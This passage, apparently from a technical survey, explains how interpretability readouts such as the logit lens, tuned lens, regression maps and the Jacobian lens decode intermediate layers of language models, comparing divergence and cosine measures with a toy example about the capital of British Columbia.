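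A cosine can also compare the logit vectors of two layers to measure whether they score the whole vocabulary in a similar pattern. Every token counts equally, including the tens of thousands that the model would never produce at that position.

The third version compares the directions that two lenses assign to the same token. A lens that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $J_l$ before the usual readout gives token $w$ a logit proportional to the inner product of $h_l$ with

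$$d_l(w) = J_l^{\top}\,\Gamma^{\top} u_w$$

Here $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding and $\Gamma$ holds the gains of the final normalisation, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out for the Jacobian lens. In that lens, $J_l$ is an average derivative. The logit lens is the special case where $J_l$ is the identity, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the two lenses coincide at the last layer. The cosine between their directions for "Victoria" measures how similarly they score that token from the hidden state. The calculation doesn't use any particular prompt, so it can't show how close an early prediction is to the final one.

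*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) shows that cosine distance can fall while KL divergence rises. The study gave three models pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as the bank of a river and a bank for money, and compared the two sentences layer by layer. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine distance between the hidden states rose from 0.07 in the early layers to 0.22 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.17 in the late layers. The distance between the logits kept rising, and the KL divergence rose from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the logit distance also fell in the late layers, but the KL divergence kept rising.

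Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers keep the two senses apart in a form that cosine similarity captures poorly. When they swapped late-layer states between the sentences, about 95% of the top ten predicted tokens went along with the swapped state. This confirms that the late states hold the distinction, though the swap could hardly fail at the last layer, since that state alone determines the output. Part of the gap between the KL divergences and the cosines may also be an artefact of the readout, because their description of it does not mention the final normalisation. If they left it out, the growing length of the hidden states would inflate the late KL divergences but not affect the cosines.

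### Why logits need centring

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged but can change the cosine between two logit vectors. The raw toy logits, (1.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (2.0, 1.8, 0), have a cosine of 0.81. Adding 10 to all six numbers raises it to 0.998, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 0.29. A large shared constant makes both vectors point mainly in the direction (1, 1, 1), so their cosine is close to 1 whatever the tokens' relative scores are.

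Centring, which subtracts each vector's mean from its entries, removes the constant. The early logits become (0.83, −0.47, −0.37) and the final ones (0.73, 0.53, −1.27), with a cosine of 0.52. The logit for Victoria has gone from below average to above average, a change that was largely hidden in the raw cosine. The centred cosine is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of logits, and temperature doesn't affect it.

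With centring, it also doesn't matter whether a program returns logits or log-probabilities, because the two differ only by a constant at each position. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their raw cosine tends to be high even when the predictions differ. In the toy example, it is 0.88 before centring and 0.52 after.

### How KL divergence and cosine are related

Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, give the algebra that connects these measures. They use it to compare a model's output before and after part of the prompt has been cut, but it holds for any two logit vectors. Let $a$ and $b$ be the centred logits, $V$ the vocabulary size and $T$ the temperature. As $T$ rises, both distributions become nearly flat, and expanding the divergences around a flat distribution gives

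$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2VT^2}, \qquad \mathrm{JS} \approx \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{8VT^2}$$

At high temperature, then, KL divergence in either direction and Jensen-Shannon divergence all become multiples of the same squared distance. That distance splits into two parts:

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \big(\|a\|-\|b\|\big)^2 + 2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|\,\big(1-\cos(a,b)\big)$$

The squared difference in length reflects confidence, because a longer centred vector has more widely spread logits and so gives a sharper distribution. The cosine term reflects the pattern, which is which tokens score above others and by how much. In the toy example, confidence accounts for 0.29 of the squared distance of 1.82 and pattern for 1.53, so most of the change between the two layers is in the pattern.

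At a temperature of 16, the approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.00118 nats for the toy layers, close to the exact value of 0.00116. At the ordinary temperature of 1, it gives 0.30 nats, while the exact value is 0.19. KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence normally weight tokens by probability, so a few likely tokens largely determine the result, and the centred cosine can't replace either divergence.

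Lei and Liu compared measures of change by deleting a sentence containing evidence for the answer to a question and, separately, an equally long sentence without such evidence. When neither deletion changed the model's answer, the centred cosine showed a larger change for the evidence sentence in 82.7% of pairs, compared with 70.3% for Jensen-Shannon divergence and 50% expected by chance. Excluding the 1,000 most likely tokens barely changed the cosine's score (82.4%), so the signal was present even among tokens the model would hardly ever produce. The angle between the final normalised hidden states did about as well, at 82.5%.

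The ordering reversed in a test of whether compressing the prompt had made the model lose a correct answer. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the centred cosine scored 72 to 79, Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 81 to 83, and checking whether the answer had changed scored 97 to 98. The cosine's equal weighting of tokens could be a disadvantage for an early layer's next-token prediction, because the layer's scores for thousands of irrelevant tokens may be mostly noise, and each counts as much as the score for Victoria.

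### The choice of target

A KL curve also depends on what the layers are compared with. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 XL for the last word of 330 English idioms and decoded all 48 layers with the logit lens. They plotted KL divergence from both the model's full final-layer distribution and a one-hot distribution, which gives the model's top token a probability of 1.

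The divergence from the full final distribution always reaches zero at the last layer. The divergence from the one-hot target is $-\ln q_l(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is the model's top token, and it ends well above zero whenever the final distribution is spread out. At the last layer it averaged 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for incorrect ones, equivalent to probabilities of about 65% and 15% for the chosen word. The two divergences move in opposite directions in the toy example. Between the early layer and the last, the divergence from the full distribution falls from 0.19 to 0, while the divergence from the one-hot target, Vancouver, rises from 0.45 to 0.67 because Vancouver's probability falls as Victoria's rises.

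Brothers and colleagues prefer the one-hot target because it separates right from wrong completions. A randomly chosen wrong completion had a higher final value than a randomly chosen right one about 92% of the time. But this figure uses only the last layer, so it reflects the model's confidence in its output and can be calculated without intermediate predictions. Confidence also differs from correctness. After "never", the model correctly answered "mind" with a probability of only about 3%, and Brothers and colleagues acknowledge that a confident mistake would go unnoticed.

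They also plotted the cosine between the hidden state at each layer and the embedding of the target token. The cosine rose through the network as the hidden state moved towards the most likely next token. Because GPT-2 embeds and unembeds with the same matrix, the cosine roughly tracks the token's logit divided by the length of the hidden state. It doesn't depend on the logits of competing tokens, so it can rise while the token's probability falls, as Vancouver's logit does in the toy example.

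### Reporting a comparison

A reader can interpret a KL curve only if its author states the direction, the target, the units and any smoothing constant. *Surrogate Fidelity* uses nats and Belrose and colleagues use bits, and the same divergence is a 44% larger number in bits. For a cosine, the author should name the vectors and say what was subtracted from them. Centring logits subtracts each vector's own mean over the vocabulary, whereas the correction in *Gotta Catch them all* removes content that different hidden states share.

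Layer numbers need a convention. *Surrogate Fidelity* counts the token embedding as layer 0, so a model with 28 layers has 29 points on its curve. Comparisons between models of different sizes should also use relative depth, since layer 20 is near the end of a 28-layer model but less than a third of the way through a 64-layer one. The readout matters just as much, including whether it applies the final normalisation and whether it keeps the last transformer layer.

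The average error of an early prediction is the KL divergence from the final one, computed at each position and then averaged. To measure bias, Belrose and colleagues average the distributions over positions first and then compute the divergence between the averages. The bias can never exceed the average error. They found a bias of 4 to 5 bits for the logit lens at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, so its average error at those layers is at least that large.

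Finally, a divergence or an agreement rate needs a baseline that uses nothing from the prompt, such as the frequency of each token in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, a trained readout of the first layer ranked one of the ten most frequent tokens first more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the final output. About 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. Guessing common words would produce some agreement anyway, because these ten tokens make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia, so the unchanged 20% doesn't by itself show that the first layer used the prompt to find the answer. In the toy example, the early layer is 0.19 nats from the final output, only slightly closer than a guess that gives all three options the same probability, which is 0.21 nats away.

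## Training a readout to match the final distribution

Part of the divergence between a logit-lens prediction and the final output can come from the readout itself. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to reduce that part. It adjusts each hidden state before decoding it, learning a separate adjustment for each layer by comparing the decoded distribution with the model's final one. According to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, the software library by FAR and the research group EleutherAI that implements the method, the idea came from EleutherAI's Igor Ostrovsky and Stella Biderman.

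### From a constant to a translator

To replace the constant that the later layers may add on every input, Belrose and colleagues begin by adding a learned bias $b_l$ to the hidden state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l), \qquad \text{where } \mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$$

The bias is the same for every prompt and position. In the toy example, the later layers add 0.5 to Vancouver's logit and 1.6 to Victoria's, and subtract 0.3 from that of "other". A bias with these values would decode this prompt perfectly, but it would also add 1.6 to Victoria's logit after "The capital of Alberta is". Training fits a single bias to many texts, so its value for a fairly rare word like "Victoria" is probably close to zero.

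A constant can't correct representational drift either, because adding the same vector to every state leaves the information along the wrong direction. A matrix $A_l$ can map the direction that layer $l$ uses onto the one that the unembedding reads, which gives the full formula:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_l, b_l)$ the translator for layer $l$. Softmax turns the resulting logits into the distribution $q_l$. If $A_l$ is the identity matrix and $b_l$ is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

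The translator applies a linear map to one hidden state at a time, so it can't bring in information from other positions, as attention does, or perform the nonlinear steps of an MLP. Anything it decodes must already be in that state in a form the map can extract.

Belrose and colleagues relate the tuned lens to model stitching, in which researchers use a learned map to join the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. Earlier studies found that an affine map (a matrix and a bias) is enough to join independently trained networks with little loss of performance. The tuned lens joins a middle layer directly to the output layer of the same network.

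### The output as the target

Training leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adjusts only the translators, to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l)\big]$$

where $p$ is the final-layer distribution and the average runs over positions in a large sample of text. This is a form of distillation, which trains one predictor to reproduce the full probabilities of another.

An alternative is to train the readout on the token that actually comes next in the text. When the target is instead the final layer's distribution, the derivative of the loss with respect to the readout's logits is $q_l - p$. In the toy example, this is 0.13 for Vancouver, −0.25 for Victoria and 0.12 for "other" at the early layer, so gradient descent raises Victoria's logit and lowers the other two until Victoria's probability reaches 0.42, as in the final layer. When the target is the true next token,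 "Victoria", the derivatives are 0.64, −0.83 and 0.19, and training keeps pushing Victoria's probability towards 1.

A readout trained on true tokens could predict the correct token where the model itself predicts a wrong one. A researcher couldn't then tell whether the model's hidden state contained the answer or the readout had learned it from the training text. Belrose and colleagues use the model's output distribution as the target so that training doesn't push the readout to learn anything the model hasn't.

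The same worry arises with probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states to detect a labelled property such as a word's part of speech. Barez and colleagues describe Hewitt and Liang's 2019 proposal to check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe learns those almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy may come from its own capacity rather than from what the hidden states encode.

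On much ordinary text, training a readout to match the model's final distribution should give a similar result to training it on the actual next tokens. If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the next tokens, both losses would have the same optimum given enough data. The results differ where the model is systematically wrong, because a readout trained on the final distribution learns to reproduce the model's errors. This is useful for studying how the model arrives at its output, including its mistakes. However, the final distribution is a poor target for finding facts that the model represents but doesn't output, because the loss penalizes a readout for predicting them.

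The final layer's output also provides more information per position than the text does, because it gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary rather than a single token.

### What this direction of KL divergence rewards

The readout incurs a heavy penalty for giving almost no probability to a token that has high probability at the final layer. This penalty affects what the readout predicts when the hidden state contains too little information to determine the final distribution. If the states after "The capital of British Columbia is" and "The capital of Alberta is" were identical at some early layer, the readout would have to give the same distribution for both prompts. The table shows invented final probabilities and the single distribution that best fits both prompts under each direction of KL divergence.

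| | Victoria | Edmonton | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output, British Columbia | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Final output, Alberta | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Best readout, KL from final to early | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| Best readout, KL from early to final | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Minimizing the divergence from the final distribution to the early one gives the plain average of the two distributions. Minimizing the divergence from early to final gives their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one. With the geometric mean, "other" gets 32%, although it gets no more than 9% for either prompt, because it is the only option with a non-negligible probability for both.

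If a state carried no information about the output, the best readout under the tuned lens's loss would be the model's average output over all text. This probably explains much of what Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B, where a trained readout of the first layer usually ranked one of the ten most frequent tokens first.

The same property reduces systematic bias. If the readout could add a separate constant to each token's logit, training would adjust the constants until each token's average probability equalled its average in the final output, which is the definition of zero bias. The tuned lens is less flexible, because $b_l$ has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens and is added before the normalisation, but it can still remove much of the bias.

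### The training recipe

Belrose and colleagues start each translator at the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. They use stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and train for 250 steps. The learning rate starts at 1.0, or 0.25 if the readout keeps the last transformer layer, and decays linearly. They clip the gradient to a norm of 1.

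Each training step uses $2^{18}$ tokens (262,144) in 128 chunks of 2,048, and the whole run uses about 66 million tokens. Where possible, the text comes from the model's own pretraining validation data, with a separate portion kept for evaluation. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation sets, so their readouts use the validation set of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

The recipe includes a weight decay of $10^{-3}$, which pulls parameters towards zero. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models process images, writes the translator as $h + Wh + b$, with $W$ starting at zero. In this form, weight decay pulls the translator back towards the logit lens, so the readout departs from it only where the data support doing so. The same decay would be an odd default for a matrix that starts as the identity, because it would pull the matrix away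 from its starting point.

Training all the translators for a model takes under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs, and Belrose and colleagues have released trained translators for the most commonly used models.

Training takes so little compute partly because the tuned lens reuses the model's unembedding. In the largest GPT-2, which has a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, a translator has about 2.6 million parameters. A new unembedding for one layer would have about 80 million, and new ones for all 48 layers would have 3.8 billion, more than twice as many as GPT-2 itself. The difference is even greater for BLOOM, which has a much larger vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and a larger batch, and often gave worse perplexity.

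### Perplexity and bias by depth

The main evaluation used 16.4 million tokens of held-out text for each model. In the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the network, and its results varied less between models. Its perplexity fell steadily with depth. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at much earlier layers than the logit lens did.

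Belrose and colleagues tested the logit lens and the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, with and without the last transformer layer in the readout. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity in both cases, so its translator corrects something that keeping the last layer does not. The tuned lens also had significantly less systematic bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

These results show that the translators work on text they were not trained on. They are weaker evidence that the model refines its prediction smoothly. Every translator is trained to match the same final distribution, and translators at later layers have less remaining computation to approximate. Some of the steady improvement with depth would therefore be likely even if the model reached its answer abruptly.

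### Transfer between layers and to fine-tuned models

To see how much the translators differ, Belrose and colleagues applied each one to the hidden states of other layers in Pythia 12B. They define the transfer penalty as the increase in cross-entropy loss compared with the translator's loss on the layer it was trained on. The penalties were generally low, especially between neighbouring layers.

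They also compared these penalties with the similarity between the layers' covariance matrices, their earlier measure of representational drift. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.78, so translators transferred better between layers with more similar covariance. This strengthens the indirect evidence for drift, because a transfer penalty directly measures how much worse decoding gets. But distant layers tend to have both dissimilar covariance and high penalties, so distance alone could produce much of the correlation.

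Translators did worse when moved from a layer with Pythia's two outlier dimensions to a layer without them than when moved in the opposite direction. A translator trained with the outliers probably learns to rely on them or compensate for them, and this adjustment is wrong where they are missing.

Translators trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues combined translators trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's unembedding and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher with LLaMA's translators. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference. They conclude that fine-tuning barely changes the representations that the tuned lens uses. If so, researchers would not need to train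 a new lens for every fine-tuned version of a model. This result comes from one pair of models, and more extensive training after pretraining might change the representations more.

### Fitting the hidden state instead of the output

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a simpler way to convert early states. They run the model on sample sentences, record the hidden state at layer $l$ and the final state at the same position, and use linear regression to find the matrix that minimizes

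$$\sum_s \|A\,h_l^{(s)} - h_L^{(s)}\|^2$$

where $s$ runs over the sentences. There is no bias term and no need for gradient descent. They fitted each matrix on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, a tiny fraction of what the tuned lens uses. The same method can map any layer to any later one.

The squared error penalizes a mistake in any coordinate of the final state, even if the unembedding makes little use of it, so coordinates with unusually large variance can dominate the fit. The tuned lens's loss penalizes only mistakes that change the output probabilities.

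The two objectives also give different results when the same early state can lead to either of two final states. Regression predicts the average of the two final states. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, decoding that average is the same as averaging the logits, which produces the geometric mean of the two distributions. In the example of the two provincial capitals, a regression readout would therefore give "other" a probability of 32%, while a readout trained on KL divergence from the final distribution to the early one would give it the correct 9%.

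In the 48-layer GPT-2, a readout fitted by regression matched the model's top token more often than decoding the raw state did, by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to layer 44. In the early layers, its top token matched the model's 28% to 45% of the time and was among the model's ten most likely tokens 62% to 82% of the time.

The difference was even larger in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. In its first ten layers, raw decoding almost never matched the model's choice. Yom Din and colleagues decoded 50 sentences at 25 depths and judged by hand whether each of the top five words was grammatically plausible. They accepted 85.4% of the words from regression and 52.8% from raw decoding.

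The matrices depended somewhat on the text used to fit them. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted GPT-2's matrices on Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the reverse, top-token agreement fell by a relative 5% to 8%. BERT's scores hardly changed.

They also tested whether the readout could save computation by stopping at an early layer once its prediction was confident enough. At a target of 95% agreement, a 24-layer GPT-2 skipped an average of 13.8% of its layers with regression, compared with 5.9% with raw decoding.

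*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) shrinks the matrix further by replacing it with the product of two narrow matrices, whose inner width is 1% of the hidden state's. In the largest GPT-2, all the information from the early state would have to pass through 16 numbers, and the two matrices would have 51,200 parameters per layer instead of 2.6 million.

Neither Belrose and colleagues nor Yom Din and colleagues directly compared the tuned lens with regression, though both groups described this comparison as useful future work. Their results use different measures and don't establish which method is more accurate.

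### Recurrent models and images

The tuned lens does not depend on attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied it to Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent network. These networks keep a fixed-size memory of the text instead of attending to every earlier token, but their layers, like a transformer's, normalise their input and add their output to a running sum. In three Mamba models and one RWKV model, the tuned lens had significantly lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

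In Mamba's earliest layers, however, even the tuned lens mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. But GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, and in nostalgebraist's plots the input token was no longer the top prediction after one layer, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The tuned lens did much worse on images. Krojer and colleagues studied language models that receive an image as a series of visual tokens, vectors that each represent a small patch. They trained tuned lenses on the visual tokens from 2,000 images, then used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the top five decoded words related to the patch or to the rest of the image. They tested the three combinations of language model and image encoder on which the logit lens had done worst and the one on which it had done best. Their own method,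 LatentLens, compares each visual token with stored hidden states of words from about three million captions and returns the closest matches.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

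The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and lowered it in the other three. With OLMo and CLIP, it helped in the early layers, but in layers 24 to 31 the share was 31 to 44 points lower than with the logit lens. Krojer and colleagues found this surprising, since starting from the identity and using weight decay should keep the readout close to the logit lens.

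The choice of target may explain the result. Krojer and colleagues trained only the component that feeds images into the language model, and they computed the loss only on the words of the caption. Nothing trained the model to output anything meaningful at the position of an image patch, so a readout could match its output there perfectly and still not describe the patch. Alternatively, the translators may have been badly trained, since they had only about 1.15 million visual tokens to learn from. The translators' KL divergence from the final output would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison reports only the judge's ratings. LatentLens's scores of 62% to 77% suggest that the hidden states held information about the image that both other lenses missed.

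### Answers that appear too early

The central objection to the tuned lens is that a readout trained to predict the output may produce an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose the state at layer 10 encodes "British Columbia" and "capital" separately, and the model doesn't retrieve "Victoria" until layer 20. In the training text, the model often outputs "Victoria" or "Vancouver" after mentions of British Columbia, and the names of capital cities after mentions of capitals. A translator can add these two tendencies and rank "Victoria" first at layer 10. The loss would be low, and the trajectory would seem to show the model reaching its answer ten layers early.

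Using the model's output as the target discourages the readout from learning facts that the model lacks, but it also trains the readout to imitate the computation of the later layers.

Barez and colleagues make this objection in their survey, warning that the learned maps may hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output. As evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does, they cite *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens. That paper describes early tuned-lens readouts as tending to "skip to the answer" instead of showing intermediate concepts.

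The same paper sometimes found this problem in another readout, the template lens, which gives each of about 12,700 words a direction calculated from the average hidden state just before the word would naturally appear. The paper notes that both lenses fit a linear predictor of the model's output. Because their fitting procedures are quite different, finding the same problem in both makes it more likely that the shared goal of predicting the output is the cause.

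The translator can use only what is in the hidden state, so when a tuned lens gives the final answer at an early layer, the state there contains at least enough information to predict that answer. The model may not have computed the answer yet, because the translator could have learned the association itself, which is probably more likely when the association is common. In Pythia 12B, the tuned lens became very confident at early layers after the input "It was the best of times", the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Belrose and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization. A translator trained on 66 million tokens of mixed text has had little chance to learn that particular passage, so the early answer more likely comes from the model. The source of the answer is less certain for a capital city that appears often in the training text.

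The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't learn shortcuts, but it misses information that isn't yet in the final layer's format. It therefore tends to detect an answer at too late a layer, while the tuned lens may detect it too early. When the two lenses give different layers, finding out which is closer requires intervening on the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues developed one such test, causal basis extraction. The exact layer matters less for some practical uses, such as detecting prompt injections, because the prediction trajectories only have to differ between normal and manipulated inputs.

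## Reading a layer by its average effect on later outputs

A tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, so it can give an answer that the later layers have not computed yet. The Jacobian lens also multiplies each hidden state by a matrix before decoding it, but this matrix is the average effect, over many texts, of small changes in the hidden state on the model's last layers, and is not trained to predict anything. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find concepts that a model is using but may not be about to output, such as an intermediate step in a chain of reasoning.

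### From a derivative to a lens

A derivative measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. If raising one coordinate of the hidden state at layer 10 by 0.01 raises a coordinate of the final state by 0.03, the derivative is 3. The Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives, with a row for each coordinate of the final state and a column for each coordinate of the earlier state. It is the same size as the matrix in a tuned lens's translator. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the earlier state gives the approximate change in the final state.

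The later layers are nonlinear, so this table differs from prompt to prompt. It also depends on the position $t$ of the change and the position $t'$ of the effect. Attention carries information only forwards, so $t'$ is either the same position or a later one. The Jacobian lens averages over prompts, starting positions and all the positions they can affect:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\partial h_L^{(t')} \big/ \partial h_l^{(t)}\,\big], \qquad t' \ge t$$

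It then decodes a hidden state in the usual way, after multiplying it by this matrix:

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_l h_l))$$

The Jacobian matrix can correct for representational drift. Suppose that layer 10 stores "Victoria" in coordinate 1, the unembedding reads it from coordinate 2, and the layers in between copy the value across. The logit lens applies the unembedding at layer 10, when coordinate 2 is still empty. The Jacobian has a large entry linking coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, so multiplying by it copies the value to where the unembedding reads it.

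A Jacobian computed on a single prompt describes the model's behavior on that prompt much more exactly than an average over many prompts does. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, modified the derivative calculation so that the resulting matrices almost exactly reproduced a model's prediction for one input, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a single-prompt Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with its particular use of that concept in one text. For example, strengthening the representation of British Columbia might mainly make "Victoria" more likely in a geography question and "rain" more likely in a weather report. Averaging over many texts partly cancels these specific effects and leaves the most consistent one, a greater chance of mentioning the province.

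### Fitting the matrix

The default lens uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. For each sequence, the program runs the model and stores the hidden states. It then takes one coordinate of the target layer and uses backpropagation to compute its derivative with respect to every number in the earlier layers. Each backward pass produces one row of each earlier layer's matrix, so each sequence needs one pass per coordinate of the hidden state. The program averages the results over positions and then over sequences. The model's weights don't change, and the text needs no labels.

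The formula averages over later positions, but the published pseudocode sums over them. Normalisation removes any difference in overall scale, but the sum still gives more weight to changes early in a sequence, because they can affect more later positions. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) follows the reference code, which leaves out the first 16 positions and the last one. In a sequence of 128 tokens, a change at the first position used can affect 111 positions, including its own, while a change at the last position used can affect only its own.

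For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the penultimate layer's state instead of the final layer's. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readout, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities. One variant of the logit lens, by contrast, keeps the last layer.

Other choices mattered less. Using the median instead of the mean, or holding attention patterns fixed while taking derivatives, gave fairly similar results. The amount of text also had only a modest effect. A lens fitted on 10 sequences (1,280 tokens) beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens at recovering known intermediate concepts. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on about 66 million tokens.

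Fitting the lens takes more text for early layers than for late ones. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis, fitted it to the 24-layer GPT-2 medium on 100 sequences, which took 40 minutes on one L4 GPU. The error in the matrix was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sequences, and it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many sequences to match layer 20's precision.

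### Prediction and influence

Regression and the derivative can give very different readouts. Regression estimates the probable final state from the state at an earlier layer, while the derivative measures which outputs a small change to that earlier state would make more likely.

Suppose one number in the state at layer 10 is 1 when the text is about British Columbia and 0 otherwise, and a later MLP adds 3 to Victoria's logit whenever this number exceeds 0.5. In a regression over many prompts, Victoria's final logit would be 3 higher when the number is 1. A readout fitted this way would raise Victoria's logit at layer 10, before the later MLP has run. The derivative of Victoria's logit with respect to the number is zero, because changing 1 to 1.01, or 0 to 0.01, does not cross the threshold. The Jacobian lens, which uses derivatives, would therefore leave Victoria out at layer 10. It could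 still show a word related to the province if raising the number slightly made the model more likely to output that word.

Real MLPs respond more gradually than this, so their derivatives are rarely exactly zero and the Jacobian lens includes some of the later computation. The example shows why the lens should skip to the answer less often than a regression does, but the lens may still do so sometimes.

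Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that under one condition the difference disappears. Let $f$ be the function that takes a hidden state to the average of the final states at the same and later positions. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

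The left-hand side is the average Jacobian, and the right-hand side is the linear regression slope. In the British Columbia example, if the prompts followed a bell curve, a few would fall right at the threshold, where the derivative is enormous. Those few would raise the average derivative to exactly the regression slope.

Yan and colleagues therefore interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximation to the best linear predictor of the model's future final states. The lens would have the same fault as regression if the approximation were very close, but hidden states are not Gaussian. The number in the example, for instance, takes only two values. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the errors due to non-Gaussian states and to nonlinear layers both grew with a layer's distance from the output. The average Jacobian and the regression slope should therefore differ most in the earlier layers,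 where skipping to the answer is a greater risk.

The regression and Jacobian matrices can differ even when the states are Gaussian. The equation treats the final states as a function of one hidden state, but in a transformer they depend on other positions too. Regression includes the effects of anything that tends to occur alongside the hidden state elsewhere in the prompt. The Jacobian holds the other positions' states at that layer fixed, so it measures only the effects that pass through the chosen state.

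### Why later positions matter

A model often retrieves information before using it in a prediction. In the sentence "British Columbia has a mild coast, and its capital is", it may retrieve "Victoria" at "Columbia", even though the next word is "has". Strengthening the representation of Victoria there would hardly affect the prediction at "Columbia", but it would affect the prediction at "is", eight words later. A derivative restricted to the prediction at "Columbia" would therefore show little trace of the capital. Including later positions in the average lets the lens detect information that the model has stored for later use.

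The evidence is mixed on how much the lens gains from including effects on later positions. An outside review of the Anthropic results concluded that versions of the lens restricted to the same position only mildly outperformed the logit lens at recovering intermediate concepts, so most of the advantage came from later positions. Yan and colleagues found a smaller effect in Qwen3-8B. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten tokens. The average per prompt was 18.7 for the standard lens, 17.1 with only same-position effects and 15.0 without same-position effects.

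Their results also suggest that averaging over every pair of positions adds noise. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total size of the derivatives. Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count to 22.1, with gains on five of the six sets of prompts. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5. They fitted all these lenses to a single model, using the same 200 sequences.

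### Recovering known intermediate steps

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that is neither in the text nor the next token. The prompts involved chains of facts, the order of operations in arithmetic, translation, association, poetry and typing errors. For each prompt, they chose one position in advance and checked whether the concept appeared among each lens's top $k$ tokens there at any layer. They repeated this for many values of $k$ and combined the results into a score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

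The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on chains of facts and association, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so training a readout to predict that token would do little to make it show the concept.

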